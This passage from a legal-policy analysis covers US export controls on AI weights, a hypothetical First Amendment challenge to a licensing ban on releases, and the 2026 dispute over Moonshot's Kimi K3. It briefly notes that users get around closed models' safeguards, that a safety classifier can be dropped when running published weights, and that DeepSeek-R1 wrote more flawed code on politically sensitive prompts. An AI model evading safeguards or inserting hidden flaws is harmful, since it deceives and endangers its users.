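The legal theory is weakest for a hosted model, because the weights stay on the developer's machines, but that is also where the order worked best. Anthropic could comply the same evening because every request went through its own machines. The theory is stronger for an open-weight model, since sending someone the weights is about as clear a transfer of technology as there could be, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. But an order issued after publication would achieve almost nothing, because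 other people would already have copies.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, in files as large as those of Kimi K3, a single gigabit connection could have copied them more than twenty times by the time the letter came. The department could have asked Anthropic to take down its page, but it could not have relied on the regulations to stop anyone from passing on the files, because the exclusion for published weights would have put them outside export control.

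The repair would also have failed with published weights, because Anthropic's classifier is a separate system that checks requests before they reach the model, and a person running the weights on a private machine could leave it out. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It would have no such data if the weights were published.

The order encouraged some users to look at models that the US government couldn't switch off. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, and Z.ai would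 surely have published it anyway.

William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, expects over-strict controls in general to push buyers towards foreign suppliers or help create those suppliers. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he says American limits did this with earlier technologies such as night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He also objects to loose controls, because they let American technology reach China and Russia, and he concludes that the country does better to advance faster than to hold back its rivals. That is reasonable advice about competition, but it doesn't help much with a criminal who wants a hacking tool and doesn't care which country made it.

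### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the June order. He argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. The idea is sound, but much depends on which chokepoints are chosen.

The developer is the best of them, but only before release. The regulations cover unpublished weights in the United States, so BIS could require a licence before a company shares them with foreign partners for early testing, and could attach security conditions to it. Such conditions might prevent leaks like that of Mistral's Miqu, which came through a customer's employee. If an American company retrained a published model for hacking and kept the result private, BIS could also control the export of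 the new weights, because they would be unpublished even though the original weights were published.

Governments could also restrict exports of chips. Weights can be sent abroad in an evening, but the accelerators needed to run a model as large as Kimi K3 have to be physically shipped, and BIS already licenses exports of the advanced ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser are sceptical because Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap during three years of tightening chip controls, though the gap might have closed faster without them. The stronger objection is that chip controls make every large model harder to run, whether the buyer wants to attack a power grid or translate contracts, and do nothing about a model small enough for a laptop.

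A foreign customer can also rent American accelerators without importing any. As in the Anthropic case, the existing law is weak here because the transaction looks like a service. The Remote Access Security Act would help by bringing remote use of controlled chips under the regulations. Suppliers of computing power could then need a licence to serve certain foreign customers, though those they turned away might find a supplier in another country.

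Current export law is poorly suited to restricting sites that host open-weight models. Hugging Face needs no licence to send a published model abroad, because the regulations don't cover published models. If a user in another country already has both the files and a machine to run them on, no American is exporting anything that could require a licence.

### What it would take to control a first publication

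No current export rule clearly stops an American developer from publishing weights. BIS could try to stop one by letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Weights still on a company's own machines are subject to the regulations, but the developer could reply that posting them for everybody is what makes them published, so it never exports a controlled item. Most companies would probably obey the letter anyway, given the penalties. A government that wanted a dependable rule would have to change the regulations.

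To control published weights, BIS would first have to put them on the control list, by reviving 4E091 or writing a new entry, and leave out the note that excluded published models. Second, it would have to add an exception to § 734.7, as it did for files for making guns, because that section's general exclusion would otherwise release the weights from control once they were published. Third, it would have to specify that posting weights where people abroad can download them is an export. Since the Act exempts BIS from the usual notice and comment, it could do all this in a single rule with immediate effect. The Diffusion Rule took effect on publication, and BIS invited comments afterwards.

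The wording of the rule would determine who has to comply. If weights stayed controlled after publication, as gun files do, every host and hobbyist with a copy would become a possible exporter. A narrower rule could bind only the original developer, and only until the first lawful release. Even then, a developer who wanted to publish without a licence would have to screen downloaders, as Defense Distributed does. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks.

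The old threshold would also need replacing. The initial training of Reflection's Beam comes to 2.3 × 10^25 operations, even assuming two quadrillion useful operations a second for each accelerator, which is probably generous. That is less than a quarter of the 4E091 threshold of 10^26, so a rule based on that threshold would not have required any check of Beam's abilities. A test of dangerous abilities would be a better trigger, though slower and more expensive than counting operations.

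The most important choice is whether to keep the exemption for models weaker than the best open-weight model. With the exemption, the rule would not have blocked any American release in early December 2026, at least if BIS compared models by general ability, because the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dropping it would mean that American developers needed permission to publish models weaker than one that anyone could already download from China.

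## How a lawsuit against a US release ban would run

Suppose Congress, instead of leaving the matter to BIS, made it a crime to publish without a Commerce Department licence the weights of any model that scores above a set mark on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. A developer would probably sue within days, and the central dispute would be whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech.

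No court appears to have ruled on that question by early December 2026. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's answers are speech, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how a licensing law for AI would fare in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called the status of weights unclear in late October 2026. A judge would have to reason from cases about source code, films, newspapers and computer files for making guns.

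### Who could sue, and where

A plaintiff has to show that the law injures it and that a court order would help. An American developer with a finished model above the law's threshold and a plan to publish it could easily show both. It wouldn't have to break the law first, because courts hear challenges from people who face a credible threat of prosecution. It might not have to apply for a licence either. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a permit rule for news racks without applying for a permit, because the rule gave the mayor so much discretion.

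The developers with the clearest claim may not want to sue, since many of them sell to the government or need its goodwill. If the statute covered derivative models, an academic who wanted to publish a retrained one would be a more sympathetic plaintiff, much as Bernstein was. American users could also sue, which matters for foreign models because a foreign company acting abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive foreign political material by mail.

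The choice of court could affect the result. The ruling for Junger still binds federal judges in Ohio and the rest of the Sixth Circuit. In New Jersey, a developer would have to meet Judge Krause's test by showing that its particular use of the weights communicates ideas. A California developer would probably sue at home, where the opinion in Bernstein's favour is persuasive but no longer binding.

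### The request for an injunction

The developer would ask at once for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continues, because new models lose their value quickly and its own might be obsolete by the final judgment. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3. The judge would consider whether the developer is likely to win, whether waiting would cause it irreparable harm, how an injunction would affect others, and where the public interest lies. Courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so in speech cases the decision usually depends on who is likely to win.

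A lawsuit against a release ban can move fast. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 for designating it a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred government agencies and contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March, and by the next hearing both sides agreed that she could decide the case on the written record (Lawfare, a legal news site). She ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had broken the rules for agency decisions (MINT Research, 2026).

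But Lin could have reversed her preliminary order later, whereas an injunction that let a developer publish weights would be permanent in practice. The Fifth Circuit refused Defense Distributed an injunction for that reason. A developer would probably lose at this stage unless the statute was plainly invalid. If it won, the government would ask an appeals court to put the order on hold, and the permanence of publication would give that court a reason to agree. A judge who sympathised with the developer could instead schedule an early trial, or order the Commerce Department to decide on the licence by a fixed date.

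### The case that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights, because they work mainly as instructions to a machine and people don't use them to communicate with each other. One objection is that researchers learn a great deal by studying weights. Rozenshtein answers with law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. The best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart, but the same is true of every object, and if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

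The padlock analogy is a good answer to the claim that weights communicate information about themselves, but it helps less against the claim that weights are a kind of scientific data. Like model weights, the raw output of a DNA sequencer is unreadable to people, and Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect such data. He replies that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe anything.

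Mark and Scher also think weights are probably unprotected, and compare them to object code. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write in a readable language and discuss with each other. Congress would therefore be wise to restrict only the weights and let developers publish their papers and training code.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the act itself would carry a message and the First Amendment would apply. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message. Second, users may have rights of their own. The government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is unreadable, and a ban that stopped people from using language models might fail for the same reason.

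Rozenshtein thought in 2024 that this second exception would rarely matter, since most users ran closed models or accessed models through the cloud. His reasoning still holds for someone who can use the developer's online service instead, but it is weaker for a hospital that can't send patient records to another company or a researcher who needs to examine the weights.

### The case that language models are made of speech

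*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the best-developed opposing argument. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, distinguishes the program that runs a model from the weights. The program contains instructions, which courts have let governments regulate fairly freely. The weights are data, and in a language model they encode a huge collection of human writing.

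Developers also choose which texts to train on and how much to emphasize each. Paradis compares this with editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others" is expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's, so he thinks the model's weights carry a point of view.

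On readability, Paradis points out that the First Amendment protects recordings and instrumental music, even though nobody can read the marks on a compact disc and instrumental music has no literal meaning. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

The editing argument works best against a law about training data. If Congress told developers which newspapers to use, a court would surely apply strict scrutiny. But a licence based on hacking ability applies equally whichever newspapers the model learned from, and some of that ability may not come from anyone's writing. For example, OpenAI trained a test version of gpt-oss on hacking challenges, and the resulting changes to the weights are hard to describe as an edited collection of texts.

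The compact disc is also an imperfect comparison, because a disc reproduces a recording that somebody chose to make, while a model can produce endless text that nobody chose. Paradis acknowledges the difference but finds nothing in existing case law that makes it matter. That was a fair reading in 2024, but since February 2026 Krause's opinion has given courts in one part of the country a reason to ask what a particular file communicates, and to whom.

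Advocacy groups have made broader versions of the free speech argument. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and use of open models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, sees the same constitutional problem in restrictions on AI models as in the old encryption rules (EFF). In a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, EFF (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices, including its safeguards. A developer could use that argument against a licence that dictated how to build a model, but it is less relevant to a rule on who may receive the finished files.

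### Whether a model's answers are speech

A developer could also argue that a ban on distributing a model is like a ban on distributing printing presses, because people use both to produce speech. This argument is stronger if the First Amendment fully protects a model's output.

Barthold (2026), who works for the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that the First Amendment protects AI output, and that otherwise the government would decide which answers AI may give. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court has protected flag burning, films of animal cruelty and lies about military honours, so it shouldn't abandon its principles because some chatbots have done harm.

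Salib, a law professor at Houston, replies that protected speech needs a speaker who has rights. A chatbot can produce many ideas that neither its developer nor its user has had or would endorse. Its answer to a user's question is no more the user's speech than another person's answer would be. It isn't the developer's speech either, any more than a child's words are its parents' speech. Salib does accept some protection for listeners and for tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers, but courts apply that protection less strictly.

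Salib's argument fits a factual answer that the user didn't know in advance. It fits less well when somebody uses a model to draft a campaign leaflet, chooses one of the drafts and hands it out. Mark and Scher would protect that text as human speech produced with a tool. According to Lawfare's summary, Becca Branum makes the practical objection that no existing tool can establish whether a human is behind a piece of text, so if only human text were protected, governments and platforms would probably start making people prove that they are human, which would reduce their privacy.

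The Supreme Court has only hinted at these problems. In *NetChoice*, Justice Barrett asked, without answering, whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful (The Nation (2024)).

The government could lose the argument about answers and still defend a release ban. The developer could still offer the same model online, so users would lose only one way of getting its answers. The argument would be a much stronger challenge to a law that banned the model altogether or made a licence depend on the model's political opinions.

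### Which test the judge would apply

| If the judge decides that | The government must show |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Any rational basis for the law |
| Weights are speech, but the law targets what they do (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest, and no more burden on speech than that interest substantially requires |
| The law targets what the weights express (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest, and a narrowly tailored rule |
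| The licence is a prior restraint | Clear criteria and fast procedures, in addition to passing whichever test above applies |

A court could treat a capability threshold as regulating either function or content. A hacking test checks whether a model breaks into a computer, which looks like function. A biology test often scores a model's answers to questions, so Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would treat a rule based on such tests as a restriction on content. Courts might therefore review the hacking part of the statute less strictly than the biology part.

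In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) defend a California bill that would have restricted models able to help cause mass casualties. They expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny at most. They argue that such a law regulates weights because of what the weights enable, and compare it with a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

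### Intermediate scrutiny

The government would have little trouble showing an important interest. As Salib and colleagues note, the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller ones, including access to television broadcasts and the prevention of petty crime. The rule also doesn't have to be the least restrictive one. Salib and colleagues think a safety law would fail only in extreme cases, such as officials rejecting every application unread or deliberately setting a standard no developer could meet.

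Past rulings also favour the government. Mark and Scher cite a federal court in Arizona that refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, and several decisions that upheld the copyright law used against Corley. Although the courts disagreed about whether the software was speech, they all accepted that the government could regulate what it did.

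A release ban has a weakness that those rules mostly lacked, because a lawful substitute for a banned model may already be online. Judge Martin wrote in Junger's case that the government must prove its restriction would directly reduce a real harm. If the capability mark is below the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the statute stops American developers from releasing models with abilities that anyone can already download from China. The government could answer that a law can be valid without solving the whole problem, and that each additional dangerous model makes misuse more likely. But it would need evidence for the second claim. A mark above the best available model is much easier to defend, though few developers would reach it at first.

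Judges may also defer to the government on national security. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a second Pentagon designation of Anthropic, made under a different statute from the one in Lin's case. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The Nation (2025) read the Supreme Court's decision to uphold the TikTok law as good news for AI regulation. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and thinks the Court's rulings leave the government only a narrow path.

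### Strict scrutiny

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but Paradis notes that some have when national security was at stake. The best precedent for the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a law that forbade this, reasoning that any help frees resources for violence. It didn't require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open model would help terrorists in a similar way.

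The comparison with *Holder* is weaker than they suggest. The law in that case covered help given in coordination with named organisations and left people free to speak independently, even in support of the same cause. A developer that publishes weights makes them available to everyone without coordinating with anyone.

The rule would also have to be narrow. A developer could argue that the statute covers too much, because it blocks models that people use mostly for ordinary work, and too little, because closed models with the same abilities stay on sale even though users sometimes get around their safeguards. The government would have a better answer on biology, which developers can filter out with little loss of other abilities. It would struggle to call a strict limit on hacking ability narrow, because such a limit would also restrict good programming models.

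### Freedman safeguards and the licence

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the Nixon administration's request to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and later courts have used his words as a standard. Few AI model releases could meet it on current evidence. Kimi K3 occasionally succeeded in a simulated network attack, which is worrying but falls far short of showing that its release would surely cause such damage.

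Licensing systems face a less strict rule, from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because anyone whose film the board rejected had to go to court, prove that the film was lawful, and wait for a decision. In the one reported case, the first court decision took four months and the appeal six.

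The Court required three safeguards. Officials must decide within a short, fixed period. If they want to refuse, they must promptly seek a court's decision. They must also prove to the court that the refusal is justified. Officials can keep the film off the screen in the meantime, but only briefly. This temporary hold suits model weights well, because a judge can't undo their release.

Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections would give the licence a better chance of surviving if a court later decides that weights are speech, and the government would lose little by being quick and fair even if the court decides they aren't.

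The Supreme Court gave some idea of what counts as quick in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about obscene imports. It read a customs law as giving officials 14 days to start a court case and the judge another 60 days to finish it. If Congress copied those limits, a developer could wait up to 74 days, which is most of the 100 days between Moonshot's two releases. A developer could therefore lose much of the benefit of a new model even under a system that satisfied *Freedman*.

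Fourteen days is also very little time for testing, especially if a laboratory has to retrain the model. Congress could ease the problem by having developers submit an early version before training ends and by starting the fourteen-day period when the laboratory receives the final weights.

The burden of proof would be harder to reconcile with current proposals. Mark and Scher take the licensing of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors as models. Applicants in those systems have to show that their product is safe, whereas under *Freedman* the government would have to show that the release is dangerous. Tests are often inconclusive, and in those cases the burden of proof would decide whether the developer could publish.

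The government would argue that the *Freedman* rule doesn't apply because a capability test is neutral about content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for park events without the full *Freedman* safeguards, because officials weren't judging what anyone planned to say. The officials still needed clear standards that a court could check. A test of a model's hacking ability might qualify for this treatment, but a test that grades its written answers about viruses is less likely to.

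### *United States v. Progressive* and publication elsewhere

The government once persuaded a judge to block a publication on the grounds that the information in it was dangerous. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret papers and had relied on public sources and interviews, but under the Atomic Energy Act such information counts as secret from the moment anyone works it out. In March a federal judge forbade publication, reasoning that free speech would be of little use to people killed in a nuclear war.

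The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on the article. In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in the magazine's home city of Madison, published another writer's letter containing much the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. The judge's order had lasted about six months.

The government's case collapsed even though the article itself had not leaked, because the letter was a separate account of the same subject. A dispute over a licence for weights could end similarly if somebody leaked the model, or if another developer published one with the same abilities. The government could then no longer argue that refusing the licence kept those abilities from the public. Chinese open models follow the best closed ones so closely that a model with the same abilities could easily be published before an appeal was over.

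The statute would probably survive a leak of the weights. The government had nothing left to protect once the design of the hydrogen bomb was out, because that design doesn't change. AI models keep improving, so officials could concede one licence and still enforce the law against the next, more capable model. They could also prosecute whoever leaked the weights. Judges have a reason to let them, because otherwise anyone who disliked an order could defeat it by uploading the file.

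*The Progressive* is a weak precedent for either side. A single trial judge decided it, and it concerned a weapon whose effects were beyond doubt. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for justifying such an order by a speculative risk, even one to human survival.

### Vagueness and due process

A criminal law has to tell people what it forbids. A statute that banned the release of models with "dangerous capabilities" without defining the phrase would invite a vagueness challenge under the Fifth Amendment. Defining it by a score on a named test would still leave developers uncertain, because results depend on how the tester prompts the model, which tools the model has and how much retraining the tester tries. A developer could measure a score below the limit, release the model, and then learn that a government laboratory had measured a score above it. Keeping the test questions secret would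 make the result even harder to predict. Congress could solve most of this by letting developers request an official test and rely on its result.

Mark and Scher consider the other due process risks small, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that holds a licence has a stronger claim to a hearing before officials revoke it than an applicant has before they refuse one. Congress also couldn't make it a crime to have published a model before the law existed, although it could try to make hosts take the files down once the law is in force.

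Anthropic said after the June order that a process for blocking models should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026)). EFF objected that officials had imposed the order without clear and fair standards. Neither complaint would necessarily succeed in court, but a statute that met Anthropic's conditions would leave a developer with far fewer grounds to sue.

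### Whether the agency has the power

For decades, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, as GZERO Media's *SCOTUS muddies the AI regulation waters with Chevron decision* (2024) explains. If the Commerce Department interpreted "publish" to include sending weights to ten university partners, a judge would now decide independently whether Congress meant that.

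Courts also expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system therefore needs a new statute. The hypothetical law is such a statute, but the department could still exceed its authority, for instance by extending the licensing requirement to every derivative of an approved model when the statute didn't mention derivatives.

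Mark and Scher worry that the usual notice and comment process is too slow for AI, and the department might have to repeat it for every change to the capability mark. Congress could grant an exemption, as it did in export law. The department could then update the mark quickly, but developers would lose the chance to point out mistakes before the rule took effect. If Congress also copied export law's limits on court review, developers would have fewer grounds for a challenge.

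The government has a weaker case when no statute authorizes its restrictions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the White House's review of advanced models as a licensing system in practice, although officials call it voluntary and haven't published its terms. Without access to the terms, a developer would find it hard to show that officials had exceeded their own rules. A group that campaigns for limits on executive power sued on 1 September for disclosure of the terms and their legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

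### State bans and federal law

A state could pass its own release ban, as New Jersey did for gun files, but the Trump administration would probably oppose it. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in January the department set up a task force to do so. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the order is out of step with how the case law has developed. A president can't cancel a state statute by decree, so the department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with an act of Congress or the Constitution.

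A lawsuit against a state's ban would rest its constitutional argument on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade with other states. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent material online, partly because a website's owner couldn't keep its pages out of New York. A developer who posts weights on an ordinary download page can't keep them out of a particular state either. But the Supreme Court took a narrower view of the doctrine in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A state would have a better chance of defending a ban on supplying weights to its own residents than a ban on publishing them anywhere, though developers would have to screen downloaders to comply.

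A federal licensing statute could prevent much of this litigation by specifying whether states may impose stricter limits. Otherwise, a developer with a federal licence might still face prosecution in California or New York, and a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow that.

Two cases brought by Elon Musk's company xAI may influence how courts treat state AI laws, although neither concerns model weights. In July 2026 xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which Masnick (2026) criticises on Techdirt as far too broad. By November the case was before the Eighth Circuit, whose decision may settle whether an AI company can be liable without intending the harm or knowing about it (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*).

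xAI is also challenging a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers disclose information about their training data. As LawAI explains, courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what somebody must say, but they are more lenient about commercial speech. The outcome could matter for a release licence that required developers to publish their test results.

### What the court could order

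A developer would have the best chance if it asked the judge to protect only its own model. To get the whole statute struck down on free speech grounds, it would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. *NetChoice* made this harder by requiring courts to examine the full range of a law's applications, which here could include blocking the release of a model that helps people make weapons.

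Since 2025 the Supreme Court has also largely stopped trial judges from issuing injunctions that protect people who aren't part of a case. This limits what a single victory can achieve against most laws. But an order letting one developer release its weights would make that model available to everybody, though other developers would still need licences for theirs.

The judge could also choose something between upholding the statute and striking it down. If only the licensing procedure was faulty, the judge could block that part and leave in place a duty to test models before release. If the department's rule was at fault, the judge could cancel it and let officials write another, which might take a year. Lin's judgment in the Anthropic case was similarly limited. It voided the government's orders against the company but left agencies free to choose another supplier through lawful purchasing.

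If the developer won at trial and then lost on appeal, the government could prosecute new uploads and order American hosts to delete the files, but it couldn't recover copies people had already downloaded. If the developer lost at trial and won on appeal two years later, it could publish the model, but few people would still want it, and the ruling would mainly benefit the developer's next model.

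## Kimi K3 and the US attempt to restrict Chinese open models

A licensing statute like that would bind American developers, but it would not have applied to Moonshot, the Beijing company whose release of Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July 2026. American officials could restrict only the people who imported, hosted, sold or used the model. They considered several ways of doing this over about a month, then backed away.

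### From the accusation to the retreat

Parts of the Trump administration had already tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered blacklisting several Chinese laboratories and drafted supply-chain rules against their open models. Other officials worked on a public warning and on an order that would make American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all the plans. By July 2026 some of those opponents had left, and supporters of restrictions had a better argument because K3 was nearly as good as the leading American models and much cheaper.

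Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July. The following week Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In posts quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only large-scale, covert copying of American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that did such copying. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any model.

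The dates make the strongest version of the accusation hard to believe. Outsiders could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, because of the June shutdown, and a model of K3's size takes far longer than that to train. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory on distillation. They say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Their claim and Lambert's view may both be roughly right. Fine-tuning comes at the end of training and can absorb new examples in days, so Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers in a model whose ability came mostly from earlier work. The agencies also say Moonshot had been distilling older American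 models since at least mid-2025, which would have given it much more time. But their list of those models includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes under a licence that lets anyone build on it, so a model's presence on the list is not in itself evidence of theft.

Bessent made his threat while only Moonshot had the weights. It evidently didn't deter the company, which published them a few days later, on 27 July.

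The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes weeks of debate among Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. They discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, and much of the industry signed a public letter. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive. It also had a diplomatic reason to wait, because Xi Jinping was due to visit in September.

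Nearly everyone in the argument had money at stake. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models K3 undercuts, had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, regardless of where the model was made. In its published position, Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by companies based in authoritarian states.

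### How the options would work

| Option | Whom it would bind | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to the developer | Downloading and running the model |
| Supply-chain rule | American companies that import, host, sell or use the model, depending on the wording | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Emergency sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer or its property | Free downloads, if the law treats weights as information |
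| Liability for hosts | American companies that host the model for others | Companies that run their own copies |
| Official warning | Nobody, legally | Anyone without an auditor or a government customer |
| Ban on cloud dealings | American cloud companies | Private machines and foreign clouds |

The **Entity List** is part of export law. If the Commerce Department put Moonshot on it, anyone sending the company an item covered by the export rules would need a licence, which the department would usually refuse. A download of K3 moves in the opposite direction. Just Security calls it a "puzzling idea" to impose export controls on imports, and the text of the rules supports the objection. An American engineer might need a licence to send Moonshot an unpublished fix for K3, but would not need one just to download the model.

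The experience of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, suggests that a listing would not cut off American access, though Axios' sources thought it effectively would. The department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Since then, Zhipu has published GLM-5.2, NVIDIA has republished a compressed version of it, and two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have built Zhipu models into their products. A listing would make some cautious companies avoid Moonshot and could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, though advanced chips already need a licence for export to China.

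Even if officials proved that K3 contained controlled American technology distilled from Fable 5, the published exclusion would probably still free the weights from export control once they were on an open website.

**Supply-chain rules** are better suited to imports. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. These transactions can include importing, installing or using a product. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned Kaspersky's antivirus products because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of products, certain hardware and software for internet-connected cars, from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

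The Kaspersky order forbade new sales and, later, updates, but people who already had the software could keep using it. A similar order against Moonshot would bind sellers and hosts. The department would need a different justification, though, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates from its maker, while a downloaded copy of K3 gets no updates and sends no data to Beijing. The department would have to show a danger in the weights themselves, such as a tendency to write insecure code. CrowdStrike, a security company, found some evidence of this in an older model, DeepSeek-R1, which became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

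The car rule could make it harder to justify restricting Chinese open-weight models, because it exempts open-source software whose complete source code anyone can use and change. Most open-weight models wouldn't meet that definition, since their makers keep the training code and data private. But the department would still have to explain why it allowed Chinese open-source software in cars while restricting freely available Chinese weights on servers.

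A **ban on cloud dealings** could lead large cloud companies to drop K3 even if it didn't mention hosting, because of K3's licence. Any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. If American law forbade such an agreement, a large cloud company would have to drop K3 or risk being sued by a blacklisted developer. A small host needs no agreement and could continue unless the ban also covered hosting.

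The proposal to make **hosts liable** would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted responsibility for any breach. Nobody can honestly guarantee the security of a model with trillions of weights, so most large hosts would probably have stopped offering them. Microsoft already tells customers in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". An executive order can't create this kind of liability on its own, so it would have needed to rely on a statute, most likely the one on emergency powers.

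An **official warning** needs no new legal power. It influences businesses with auditors, insurers or government customers, but has no effect on hobbyists. The September 2026 advisory differed somewhat from the warning officials had considered, because its three immediate recommendations are for the American companies whose models Chinese firms query, not for businesses that use K3. The recommendations include altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

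### Emergency powers and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Under an exception that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, the president can't use the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials, whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, compact discs and news feeds.

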